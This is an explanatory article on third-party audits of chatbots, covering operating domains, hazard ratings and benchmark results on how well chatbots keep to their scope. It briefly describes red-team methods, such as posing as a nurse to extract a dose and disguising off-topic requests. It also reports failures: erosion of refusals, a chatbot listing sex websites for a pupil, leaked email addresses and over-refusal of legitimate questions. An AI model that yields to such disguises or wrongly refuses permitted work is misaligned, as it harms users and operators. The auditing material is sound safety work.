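# Third-Party Audits of AI Chatbots: Governance, Risk Controls and the Operating Domain

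## What is a third-party audit of a chatbot?

A third-party audit of a chatbot is a systematic examination of how the chatbot behaves and how the organisation that runs it manages risk. The auditor is from outside that organisation and its business partners, and assesses both the chatbot's behaviour and the risk management against requirements that exist before the audit starts, which may come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own commitments. The conclusions apply only to the chatbot's operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the organisation intends it to work. For example, an audit of a chatbot that helps teenagers with homework is poor evidence about the same software used in a hospital.

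A chatbot usually has an operator, which makes it available to users, and a model developer, which trained the language model it runs on. These can be the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, but often they are not. For example, a pharmacy chain might rent a model from a large developer and put a chatbot on its website and phone line to answer questions about medicines. The chain is the operator, and the auditor examines the chain's chatbot, which includes much more than the model.

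### The chatbot as a system

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. By itself it contains no information about this pharmacy, so the chain supplies the rest of the system. Written instructions, called the system prompt, are placed before every conversation and set the tone and the limits ("never recommend a dose"). A search step finds passages in the chain's leaflets and adds them to the customer's question. A memory carries over details from earlier conversations. Filters screen what customers write and what the model produces, and the answer reaches the customer through an interface, here a text window or a voice on the phone. The system also includes whoever edits the instructions, the pharmacist who reads the conversations that the filters flag, and the managers whose policy determines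 who may approve a change. A change to any of these parts can change the answer a customer gets, even if the model stays the same.

Researchers nonetheless do most of their testing through the API, which lets a program send text straight to a model without the chat window. This is cheap and easy to automate, but it does not test the chatbot as people use it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and on single tests the gap reached 19 points or more. To test whether the chatbots' hidden system prompts explained the gap, they added publicly circulating copies of those prompts to the API requests for five of the models. The average size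 of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4.

A chatbot's safety advice can differ depending on whether it is reached by text window, API or voice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models the same first-person account of an injury in a quarrel, thirty times by each route. Every reply by text and API told the person to get medical care, but by voice only 25 of 30 did for Claude and for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. No model asked through the API whether the person was safe, while Gemini asked in 28 of 30 replies in the text window. A tester with only the API would have overestimated how consistently the models recommend medical care and underestimated how often they ask about safety. The study used a single story, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but all four models gave medical advice less often by voice.

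An auditor also cannot apply a standard correction for the difference between API and chat-window results, because that difference varies between models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudo-science. ChatGPT-4o behaved far worse through the API than in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help forty times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

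None of these researchers could confirm that both routes led to the same model, and Lee and colleagues knowingly used different ones, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the layers around them. This gives an auditor little reassurance, because customers get whatever model and layers are behind the chat window.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from one part. A model that refuses a harmful request in isolation may still help to cause harm inside a larger product, and strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe. They write about the developers of the most capable models and leave operators aside, except to say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. Model tests are therefore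 only part of the evidence about the pharmacy's chatbot.

### The parts of an audit

The usual definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it fulfils a set of criteria. For the pharmacy, the parts might look like this.

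The subject of the audit is the chatbot and the departments that run it. The scope covers both channels (the text window and the phone line), the digital and pharmacy teams, and the period from March to August. One criterion is the chain's published promise that anyone who describes an overdose will get the emergency number in the first reply. The evidence is the logs for those months and 200 test conversations on each channel. The auditor then makes a finding, which is a conclusion about whether the evidence meets that criterion and how serious any failure is. If the text window passed every time but the phone line left out the number in 31 calls, the failure would be a serious nonconformity. Nonconformity is ISO's word for a requirement the organisation has not fulfilled. In the report, the auditor collects the findings, describes what the audit covered and gives an overall conclusion.

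Without the promise, the fact that 31 of 200 callers did not hear a number would be an observation, not a finding. Much of the published "auditing" of chatbots reports only observations of this kind.

ISO wrote these guidelines for auditing management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Auditors may use them for other audits if they give special thought to the competence needed. The guidelines apply directly to examining how the pharmacy runs its chatbot. Examining what the chatbot tells people is one of the other uses, and the auditor has to bring testing skills from elsewhere.

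### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the pharmacy chain examines itself, using its own staff or people acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the chain examines it. For example, a health insurer that wants to offer the chatbot to its members might send a team to check it first. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation or a public authority examines the chain.

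AI researchers often define the parties differently from ISO. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies in-house evaluation as first-party, contracted evaluation as second-party, and only independent evaluation as third-party. The two schemes disagree on the most common case, an outside firm that the operator hires and pays. ISO can count that firm as a third party, while the researchers' scheme makes it a second party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition than either, in which a third party is anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include an employee of the same company who works on a different team. Readers of a press release can therefore infer very little from the label "third-party" unless they know who hired the auditor.

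### What an audit is not

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming and evaluation almost interchangeably. The techniques do overlap. The products differ.

| Activity | What it produces | Example for the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A measurement of what a model or system can do | The share of 500 questions on drug interactions that it answers correctly |
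| Red-team exercise | Failures that testers provoke on purpose | A conversation in which a tester poses as a nurse and gets it to recommend a dose |
| Certification | A formal statement that an organisation meets a standard | A certificate that the chain's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Impact assessment | An account of who could be affected, and how | A study before launch of customers who would stop asking the pharmacist |
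| Audit | Findings on whether evidence meets criteria | A finding that the phone line broke the chain's promise about overdoses |

An evaluation score becomes audit evidence once a criterion states what score is good enough. Red-teaming is harder to classify because, as Bogen points out, people use the word for two jobs. One is to discover unforeseen harms, which needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. The other is to check whether a known safeguard works, which needs specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. An audit can use the results of safeguard tests directly, while the search for unforeseen harms is more useful before anyone writes the criteria.

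Certification requires an audit, which ISO classes as a type of third-party audit. Most audits do not lead to a certificate, and a certificate for how a company manages AI does not show that its chatbot answers well. Impact assessments are usually done before an audit, by the organisation itself.

Buck, in a LessWrong post, instead distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both. The argument is about the risks of the most advanced models, where most of the relevant facts have to come from the developer. It is weaker for the pharmacy because anyone can ring its phone line. An auditor who reads the company's files without calling the line misses the evidence that is easiest to get.

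### Governance controls and safeguards

The pharmacy's auditor has both governance controls and safeguards to examine. Governance controls are organisational arrangements for managing risk, such as a named person accountable for the chatbot, an approval before each release or a procedure for incidents. Safeguards are measures in the product that prevent or limit harm, such as a filter, a refusal to recommend a dose or a referral to a crisis line. Researchers have tended to study one or the other. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a narrow conception of AI auditing, in which the auditor feeds a system different inputs and assesses the outputs. Kim and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work on outcomes and call the examination of outcomes and processes together "assurance" (a word that more often means the justified confidence that results). ISO's definition does not limit audits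 to outcomes.

Either half can be sound while the other fails. Suppose the chain is well governed. A pharmacist approved the release after proper testing, and a named manager reviews incidents every week. The overdose filter still misses messages that use a street name for a common painkiller, because nobody thought of that name. Good governance will probably catch this eventually, but perhaps only after a customer has been harmed.

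Now suppose the filter catches everything the auditor tries, but anyone in the marketing department can edit the system prompt and nobody reviews the edits. A week after the auditor leaves, someone adds a line telling the chatbot to keep answers under thirty words, and the emergency number drops out of the replies. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and here it makes an accurate audit out of date within a month.

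Kim and colleagues examine both processes and outcomes because each gives "complementary but incomplete signals". They take it as a widely accepted premise that better processes cause better outcomes, and acknowledge that their framework does not establish this. The premise is reasonable, but an auditor still needs to inspect both rather than infer one from the other.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of effectiveness

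A hazard is a condition that can lead the chatbot to cause harm, such as an out-of-date leaflet among the documents it searches. Risk is the hazard judged by how likely it is and how severe the harm would be, so an old leaflet about hand cream is a small risk and an old leaflet about a blood thinner is a large one. ISO defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good effects. An auditor who wants to know which customers could get hurt needs the narrower definition.

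A control or safeguard against a hazard can fail in its design or in its operation. Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its aim if it worked as described, and operating effectiveness is whether it did work that way throughout the period the auditor examined. Suppose the chain requires a pharmacist to read every flagged conversation within 24 hours, and the logs show that pharmacists met every deadline for six months. The control operated effectively, but its design is inadequate for an overdose, where a day is far too long. A ten-minute limit might be a good design, but the control would not operate effectively if nobody was on duty on Sundays.

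The two call for different evidence. An auditor can settle much of the first by reading the policy and thinking it through, but not the second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that documentation describes intended designs and gives limited insight into how things perform in practice. To settle the second, the auditor needs records from the whole period, because a test on one day is evidence only about that day. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

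### Who wants such audits

Users have the most at stake and the least ability to check a chatbot themselves, and regulators have begun to ask for audits on their behalf. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 chatbot companies. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, lists the suicides of two teenagers among the tragedies behind the letter. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the attorneys general asked for independent third-party audits, safety tests and named responsible executives. The commercial case comes mostly from Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for bodies that assess or insure AI, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. Business buyers could share one independent assessment instead of each doing their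 own. Insurers, some of whom now exclude harm from AI, would get data for pricing policies. Operators would hear of faults before customers did, and would have evidence to offer if a court asked whether they had taken reasonable care. These groups do not all need the same audit. For example, an audit that covered only the text window would be of very little use to a buyer whose customers mostly telephone.

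## What is an operating domain, and how is one written for a chatbot?

The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, defines it in J3016, its standard on the levels of driving automation. The current definition, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), is the "operating conditions under which" a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". According to an accompanying note, these conditions can include limits of environment, geography and time of day, or a need for certain kinds of road or traffic. One car can have several domains because its parking and motorway features work in different places.

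The definition gives little help in writing a domain. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US road-safety agency, provides a checklist that sorts the conditions under six headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. The paper fills in the checklist for an imaginary feature that drives in traffic jams, so that readers can tell when to leave it off. The feature works on divided highways but not on city streets. It needs clear lane markings, a speed below 37 mph and heavy traffic, with a vehicle ahead to follow and a convoy in the next lane.

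The developer sets the operating domain, and the car should be able to detect whether it is inside. According to guidance from the University of York, the developer should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. The developer may have to narrow the conditions if it cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within them.

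### Khlaaf's argument

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes using operating domains for AI systems in general. The security firm Trail of Bits published it in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. The paper argues that most existing assessments cover general properties of a system but not where people will use it. This may do little harm with a narrow product, because the use is obvious. But a general model has so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that assessing its safety becomes "intractable".

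Khlaaf compares AI assessment with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that AI assessors should write down the conditions of one intended use and assess the risks under those conditions, without first having to work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task. A second use needs its own assessment, even if it carries the same risk, because the risk's source and consequences may differ.

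Listing a chatbot's intended uses and assessing each one works best for an operator with one product. A company that offers a general assistant to everybody can hardly list the uses, let alone assess them all. The equivalent in driving is level 5, the highest level of automation, for which the ISO standard *Road Vehicles* treats the domain as unlimited. Thorn and colleagues report that people disagreed about whether "unlimited" covers a whiteout in a snowstorm or only what a reasonable human driver would attempt. The comparison with aviation is also limited. Experts from both industries told Thorn and colleagues that the domains of cars and aeroplanes differ too much for either industry to learn much from the other. A chatbot is even less like an aeroplane than a car is.

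Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from doing what the designers intended. In safety engineering, a system can fully meet its specification and still hurt someone, so a conversation inside the operating domain can be unsafe.

Other industries have since adopted the term. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system, and a 2025 German specification defines it for AI on railways. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, argues that every AI application would benefit from a defined operating domain. These are still mostly systems that analyse images of tracks, runways or welds. For chatbots, *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) makes the related proposal that designers write out a field's technical, legal and institutional constraints and use them to guide, restrict and evaluate an AI system.

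### Five categories

In an invented example, a small education company runs a study helper for pupils aged 13 to 17 on a model it rents from a large developer. Khlaaf's five categories would apply to the study helper roughly as follows.

| Category | What it covers | For the study helper |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or education | Homework and revision |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, from end users to data labellers and human reviewers | Pupils, teachers, the employee who reads flagged conversations |
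| Vector | The part of the system from which harm can arise or spread, such as training data, source code or the interface | The chat window, photographs of exercises, the textbook passages that the helper searches |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language, race and religion | Age above all, then disability and first language |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, including data, money and people | Records of what minors have written |

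Under users and agents, Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", a person the designers place somewhere in the process. Companies often cite such a person as a safety measure without saying what the person's job is. If the employee who reads flagged conversations can only correct wrong answers, the company still has nobody to respond to a pupil in danger.

The categories are more useful for finding hazards than for drawing a boundary. Protected characteristics and assets describe who and what could be harmed, not conditions of operation such as daylight. "Education" is also far too broad for a pupil or an auditor to work out whether the helper should answer a question about contraception. A chatbot needs quite a few more categories. Khlaaf presents the list as a baseline and encourages organisations to add their own.

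### A hazard entry and its rating

Once the categories are set, the assessor goes through their combinations to look for hazards and records each hazard in a table row with a field for each category. Khlaaf's fullest example concerns software used to detect skin cancer in photographs. The hazard comes from training data that did not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is the use of the software on non-white skin. The application is human health, the user is the end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The possible effect is that the software classifies a cancer as benign or misses it.

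The assessor then rates the hazard on an index adapted from a US military safety standard. Severity has four levels: 1 (catastrophic, which includes death), 2 (critical), 3 (major) and 4 (minor). Frequency has five: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). The skin-cancer entry is rated 2B, critical and probable. Each entry also has a space for mitigations and another for a new rating once they are in place. The assessor repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

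The code 2B is less exact than it looks. An undetected skin cancer can kill, so another assessor could reasonably have written 1B. The "B" is also a judgement, because the entry gives no data on how often the software makes this mistake. Khlaaf describes the index as a product of probability and severity, but a number can't be multiplied by a letter. The codes help an assessor compare hazards and decide which to deal with first, but they don't measure how much harm to expect. The change in risk from 2B to 2C may be much larger or smaller than the change from 2C to 2D.

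Numerical likelihoods would help only if someone could estimate them. For a different hazard, Khlaaf defines "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If the study helper holds 50,000 conversations a week and the range means a share of conversations, "occasional" could mean anywhere from 50 to 5,000 failures a week. Khlaaf calls determining the probability of failures in AI systems an open problem and leaves estimating likelihoods out of the paper's scope. The paper also criticises the scoring systems used in computer security for producing subjective scores, but its own index has the same problem as long as the likelihoods are guesses.

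Part of the difficulty is that an operating domain lists what users may ask but not how often they ask it. Reliability engineers call a description of those frequencies an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a model's reliability against such a profile but, without real usage data, simulates the profile from standard test sets. After launch, an operator is better placed to estimate the profile because its logs record what people ask.

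### A domain statement for the study helper

The education company might publish the statement below or give it to an auditor, who can check the helper's behavior against it. The statement is separate from the system prompt, which is one way the company tries to keep the helper inside the domain.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The helper explains school work and sets practice questions. It does not write work for pupils to hand in, and it does not grade. |
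| Users | Pupils aged 13 to 17 with an account from their school. Teachers can see which topics a class practised, but not the conversations. |
| Subjects | Mathematics, biology, chemistry, physics, history, geography and English literature, up to the syllabus for the pupil's school year. |
| Languages | English and Spanish, including messages that mix the two. |
| Channels | Typed text on the website and in the phone app, and photographs of exercises. No voice. |
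| Hours and length | 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. local time, and at most 60 messages from the pupil in one conversation. |
| Memory | The helper keeps the school year, the subjects and the exercises of the past 30 days. It keeps nothing about health, family or feelings. |
| Excluded topics | Sexual content beyond the biology syllabus; instructions for weapons, drugs or dangerous experiments; medical and legal advice; gambling; romantic or companion role-play. |
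| Conditions for running | The distress filter is on, the school has named a safeguarding contact, and the model is the version that the company approved. If any of these fails, the helper closes. |

The company also has to say how it will recognise that a conversation has left the domain, and what the helper will do next.

| Sign | What the helper does |
|---|---|
| A harmless question outside the subjects, such as football results | Says what it can help with and offers to return to the exercise |
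| A request for an excluded topic, including one presented as homework | Declines that part and answers any part that is school work |
| Three such requests in one conversation | Ends the conversation and starts a new one without the old text |
| Any message that suggests self-harm, abuse or immediate danger, in any language | Stops the lesson, replies with care, gives the crisis line and emergency number, and alerts the safeguarding contact |
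| Signs that the user is under 13 or an adult | Pauses the account until the school has checked it |
| An unsupported language, with no sign of danger | Gives a fixed reply in that language saying which languages it supports |

Several of these lines come from what children have typed. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) studied 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a teaching chatbot that several teachers used. Pupils asked about sex, stabbing other students and building a bomb. One wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" When another asked for gay sex websites, the chatbot supplied a list. The two teachers interviewed for the paper wanted tools restricted to the syllabus, partly because answers beyond it confused weaker pupils. One teacher had noticed far more inappropriate questions when pupils worked alone, which is how most of them would use a homework helper.

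The pupil who asked about being a mistake shows why the table needs more than "decline". A car that leaves its domain can pull over, which is safe or nearly safe. If the helper had told that pupil it can only discuss school work, it would have treated the pupil badly, even though it left the domain correctly. The company can exclude personal advice from the helper's purpose but can't stop a 14-year-old from asking for it, so the statement needs to cover the departures that anyone could foresee.

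Here are two hazard entries for the helper in Khlaaf's format.

| Field | Home chemistry | Distress in an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Source | System design | System design |
| Hazard | The helper explains a real reaction well enough for a pupil to repeat it with cleaning products | The helper treats a pupil's distress as text to correct |
| Trigger | A question about chlorine, asked from home | A pupil writes about wanting to die in an English essay and asks for help with the grammar |
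| Application | Education | Education |
| Users and agents | Pupil | Pupil, safeguarding contact |
| Vector | Interface | Input data, distress filter |
| Protected characteristic | Age | Age, health status |
| Assets | None | The record of the conversation |
| Possible effect | Burns or poisoning | A pupil at risk of suicide gets corrected commas and no help |
| Rating | 3C | 1D |
| Mitigation | Explain the principle, leave out quantities and steps, and warn against trying it | Run the filter on essays and photographs as well as chat, and ask the pupil directly |
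| New rating | 3D | 1D until tests show that the filter catches such essays |

The chemistry hazard lies wholly inside the domain. The subject is permitted, the user is a pupil and the answer may be correct, yet somebody could still get hurt. The essay is harder to place because it is a legitimate request for help with English but also shows one of the signs that should end the lesson. Even with the ratings, the assessor still has to choose whether to spend the next month on the 3C or the 1D. Most people would choose the essay because a death is so much worse, without calculating anything from the codes.

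### Can a chatbot tell where it is?

In some fields, software can test for the boundary directly. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a method that they tried on an aviation case. Each recorded situation is a point x in a space with one axis per measurement, such as speed or altitude. Around each point i that lies inside the domain, the method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. A formula combines the bells into a single score:

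α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

The score is close to 1 if the new situation is near at least one known point, and close to 0 if it is far from all of them. A situation counts as inside the domain when its score reaches a set threshold. If a situation the engineers know is outside scores too high, the method shrinks the bell that contributes most to the score and checks again. Even with measurements like these, Christensen and colleagues call defining a domain "extremely challenging" and say that any domain only approximates the real conditions.

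A car can sense rain, but a chatbot has to judge from a sentence's meaning whether it belongs in the operating domain. The chatbot accepts any sentence and makes this judgment with the same fallible model that writes its answers. Users can also disguise their requests, as when a pupil who wants a finished essay asks for an "example". Thorn and colleagues quote draft California rules under which a manufacturer would certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the declared domain, but no chatbot operator could honestly certify the equivalent for a chatbot.

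The analogy still works for part of the study helper's statement. Ordinary software can check the hour, the channel, the number of messages, the model version and whether the distress filter is running, and it can usually recognise the language. Such conditions are worth using wherever they are sufficient. The analogy does not work for subjects and excluded topics, which are the conditions that matter most to parents.

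Nobody can list every driving situation, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all the essential ones. A chatbot's auditor can't list every situation either and has to settle for a similar standard, with less agreement about what is essential.

### How well chatbots keep to their domain

Researchers began to measure this on a large scale in 2025. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for 21 bots with narrow jobs, such as answering staff questions or scheduling medical appointments, and ran the bots on a range of models. Each bot received questions within its job and exam questions unrelated to it. In a third test, a language model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the job without changing the answer. The table gives the English results for six of the models, all since superseded.

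| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The best models did well, though Lei and colleagues say that a further disguise got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question. The smaller and cheaper models are a concern because a small education company might well choose one. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of the plain off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese, so a domain statement that names two languages needs evidence for both.

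Answering one off-topic question also made a chatbot more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues got a staff-helper bot to answer one disguised question and then tried more. With Llama-3.3, the bot's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 kept refusing the plain ones but lost most of its resistance to the disguised ones. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar weakness in an earlier chatbot for children. Its designers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to discuss only one topic, such as dinosaurs or sneakers, but it still answered other questions if a child kept asking. The study helper starts afresh after three attempts because it can't be relied on to keep refusing.

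Better instructions can help, but they can also make a chatbot refuse legitimate questions. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question that told the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of the legitimate ones. But with the same line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions. Mistral (24B) accepted 80% of legitimate questions in English but 30% in Chinese and 19% in Hindi, so an operator who tested the line only in English would have thought it worked.

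Exam questions have little to do with a bot's job, so they are easier to spot than forbidden requests from its own field, such as a question about doses put to a chatbot that may only give clinic opening hours. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this second kind on eight simulated organisations, one of them in education. Seven models answered nearly all of the plain permitted requests properly, but on average they correctly refused only 13 to 40% of the plain forbidden ones and 3 to 20% of the disguised ones. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain exam questions in Lei and colleagues' test, but only 13% of the plain forbidden requests in *Compass*. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because *Compass* gave credit only for explicit refusals and counted a reply that quietly steered the user elsewhere as a failure. But the difference also fits the idea that models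 notice a change of subject more easily than a forbidden request within the subject, such as "write my essay" put to the study helper.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, found better results for single rules. It gave models from late 2025 and early 2026 the rules of 30 invented companies. When a request involved one rule, five models made mistakes in only 2 to 4% of cases. When a request involved several rules, the same models made mistakes in 16 to 49%. GPT-5.5 did best, though it had also written the test questions. Typically, the model got one half of the request right and the other wrong, either by refusing everything or by fulfilling the forbidden part as well. A pupil who writes "explain photosynthesis and then write my conclusion" is making this kind of request.

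Liu and colleagues found that 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from chatbots in use involved more than one rule, and that these cases went wrong about three times as often as the rest. Most of the models had the most trouble with rules that require a step before the answer, such as checking who is asking. The study helper would have the same trouble with a rule to ask what a pupil has already tried before giving a hint.

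Liu and colleagues also tried 30 mixed requests on each of three city governments' public chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong. Their method deliberately looks for the combinations most likely to cause trouble, so this rate does not estimate how often residents get wrong answers. In a comparison on two models, the error rate was 4% when a language model simply read the company rules and wrote test questions from them, and 32% when the full method produced the same number of questions per company. If an operator reports that its chatbot keeps to its domain 96% of the time, an auditor should ask how the test questions were written.

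## How does the operating domain fix what the audit covers?

An auditor can plan the work from the study helper's domain statement by sorting the conversations pupils might have into three zones. Some are inside the domain, such as a question in Spanish about quadratic equations. Some are at the boundary, where the helper has to detect that a conversation is leaving the domain and respond as the company said it would. The rest are foreseeable uses outside the domain, such as a lonely pupil coming to the helper to talk. The audit has to cover all three zones, with a different standard for each.

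### Inside the domain and at its boundary

The helper should do its job well throughout the domain described in the statement. Seven subjects, three language settings (English, Spanish and a mixture) and two kinds of input (typing and photographs) make 42 combinations. At 20 test conversations each, the auditor needs 840, which is manageable. Testing every combination prevents the company from offering a good result for typed English algebra as evidence about photographed Spanish chemistry.

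The audit should test whether a chatbot follows its instructions as well as whether its answers are correct. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checked 900 real conversations between adults and 35 educational chatbots against the instructions that the chatbots' creators had written. A language model calibrated against human judgements did most of the marking. The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations. Their most common failure was skipping a required step, which happened in 53.8% of conversations and which an auditor who checked only the facts would have missed.

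At the boundary, the helper can fail by letting too much through or by turning too much away, and a single score can hide which of these is happening. Lei and colleagues, who tested bots with narrow jobs, combined the two into a measure they call operational safety:

OS = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of legitimate questions that the bot accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. In English, Qwen-3 (235B) and Mistral (24B) scored about the same, 78% and 80%, but they made different errors. Qwen accepted 99% of legitimate questions but also answered most of the disguised off-topic ones, while Mistral refused three-quarters of the disguised questions and 27% of the legitimate ones. This difference would matter a great deal to a school, so the auditor should set a separate criterion for each rate.

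### Foreseeable use outside the domain

An audit can leave out parts of the third zone that users are unlikely to reach. Hardly anyone will ask a homework helper about inheritance tax, for example. But children in distress will predictably turn to it, so the audit should cover those conversations, even though the company might argue that they are out of scope because the statement excludes personal advice.

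The school-software company Securly analysed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI on school technology between December 2025 and February 2026. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that about one in five broke the school district's rules and about one in 50 raised concerns about violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. One student asked for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly sells safety tools and classified the interactions itself. Much of the use was of ChatGPT, so the rate for a homework helper could be quite different.

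Surveys suggest that such conversations are common, though. In Ontario, about 21% of 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 had turned to a chatbot about their feelings or relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, reports in its press release *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to Negative Effects on Students* that 31% of students had held personal conversations with AI on a device or software from their school. CDT's survey covered 1,030 high school students in the summer of 2025, according to Government Technology.

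In this zone, the pupil should get a safe reply and reach a person who can help. The standard for harm is stricter here, but the standard for quality is lower, so the auditor does not have to show that the helper is a good counsellor. An auditor who left this zone out could truthfully report that every tested answer was fine even if the helper ignored a suicidal 14-year-old.

The operating domain still needs a limit, because users can do almost anything with a chatbot. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that new and unintended uses can emerge after release, and that an audit may be limited to compliance when people use the model "within reason". What counts as reasonable should depend on evidence rather than on the company's intentions. If a use appears in the chatbot's logs, in complaints or in surveys of similar users, the company can foresee it, whatever its statement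 says.

### Which evidence can the auditor take from the developer?

The education company rents its model, so some of the evidence about the helper belongs to the model developer. The auditor has three layers to consider and cannot rely entirely on someone else's results for any of them.

| Layer | What the auditor may take over | What the auditor must produce afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests of what the bare model knows about weapons or poisons, and reports on how the developer trained and secured it | Confirmation that the helper runs the tested version with comparable settings |
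| Operator's application | Published test methods and scoring rules | Results from the live helper for each zone, language and channel |
| Organisation | A current security certificate that covers the right department | Records of who approved releases and how staff handled flagged conversations |

An audit's methods are easier to reuse than its results. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas reuses definitions, test designs and grading rules from one audit to the next, but decides the scope, runs the tests and writes the findings anew each time.

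Their worked example shows why the results have to be new. It uses published figures from researchers who tested whether an old version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address placed in the conversation. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials with no examples to imitate, 51% after one example of a model giving away such data, and 84% after three. A developer could honestly report the 0%. But an operator whose application fills the conversation with earlier exchanges might have a system that behaves more like the 84%, and could not tell this from the developer's figure.

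Before relying on a developer's result, the auditor should check that it concerns the same model version, that someone other than the developer examined it, and that the tests resemble the operator's users and languages. The auditor should take more care with a favourable result than with an unfavourable one. If the bare model readily explains how to make chlorine gas, the auditor has good reason to test whether the helper does too. Even if the bare model refuses, the helper might still explain it once the system prompt tells it to assist with chemistry.

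Reports about the developer's organisation can also cover less than their descriptions suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to third-party reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The helper's auditor could learn from such a review that Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but it would be very weak evidence that the resulting safeguards work for teenagers.

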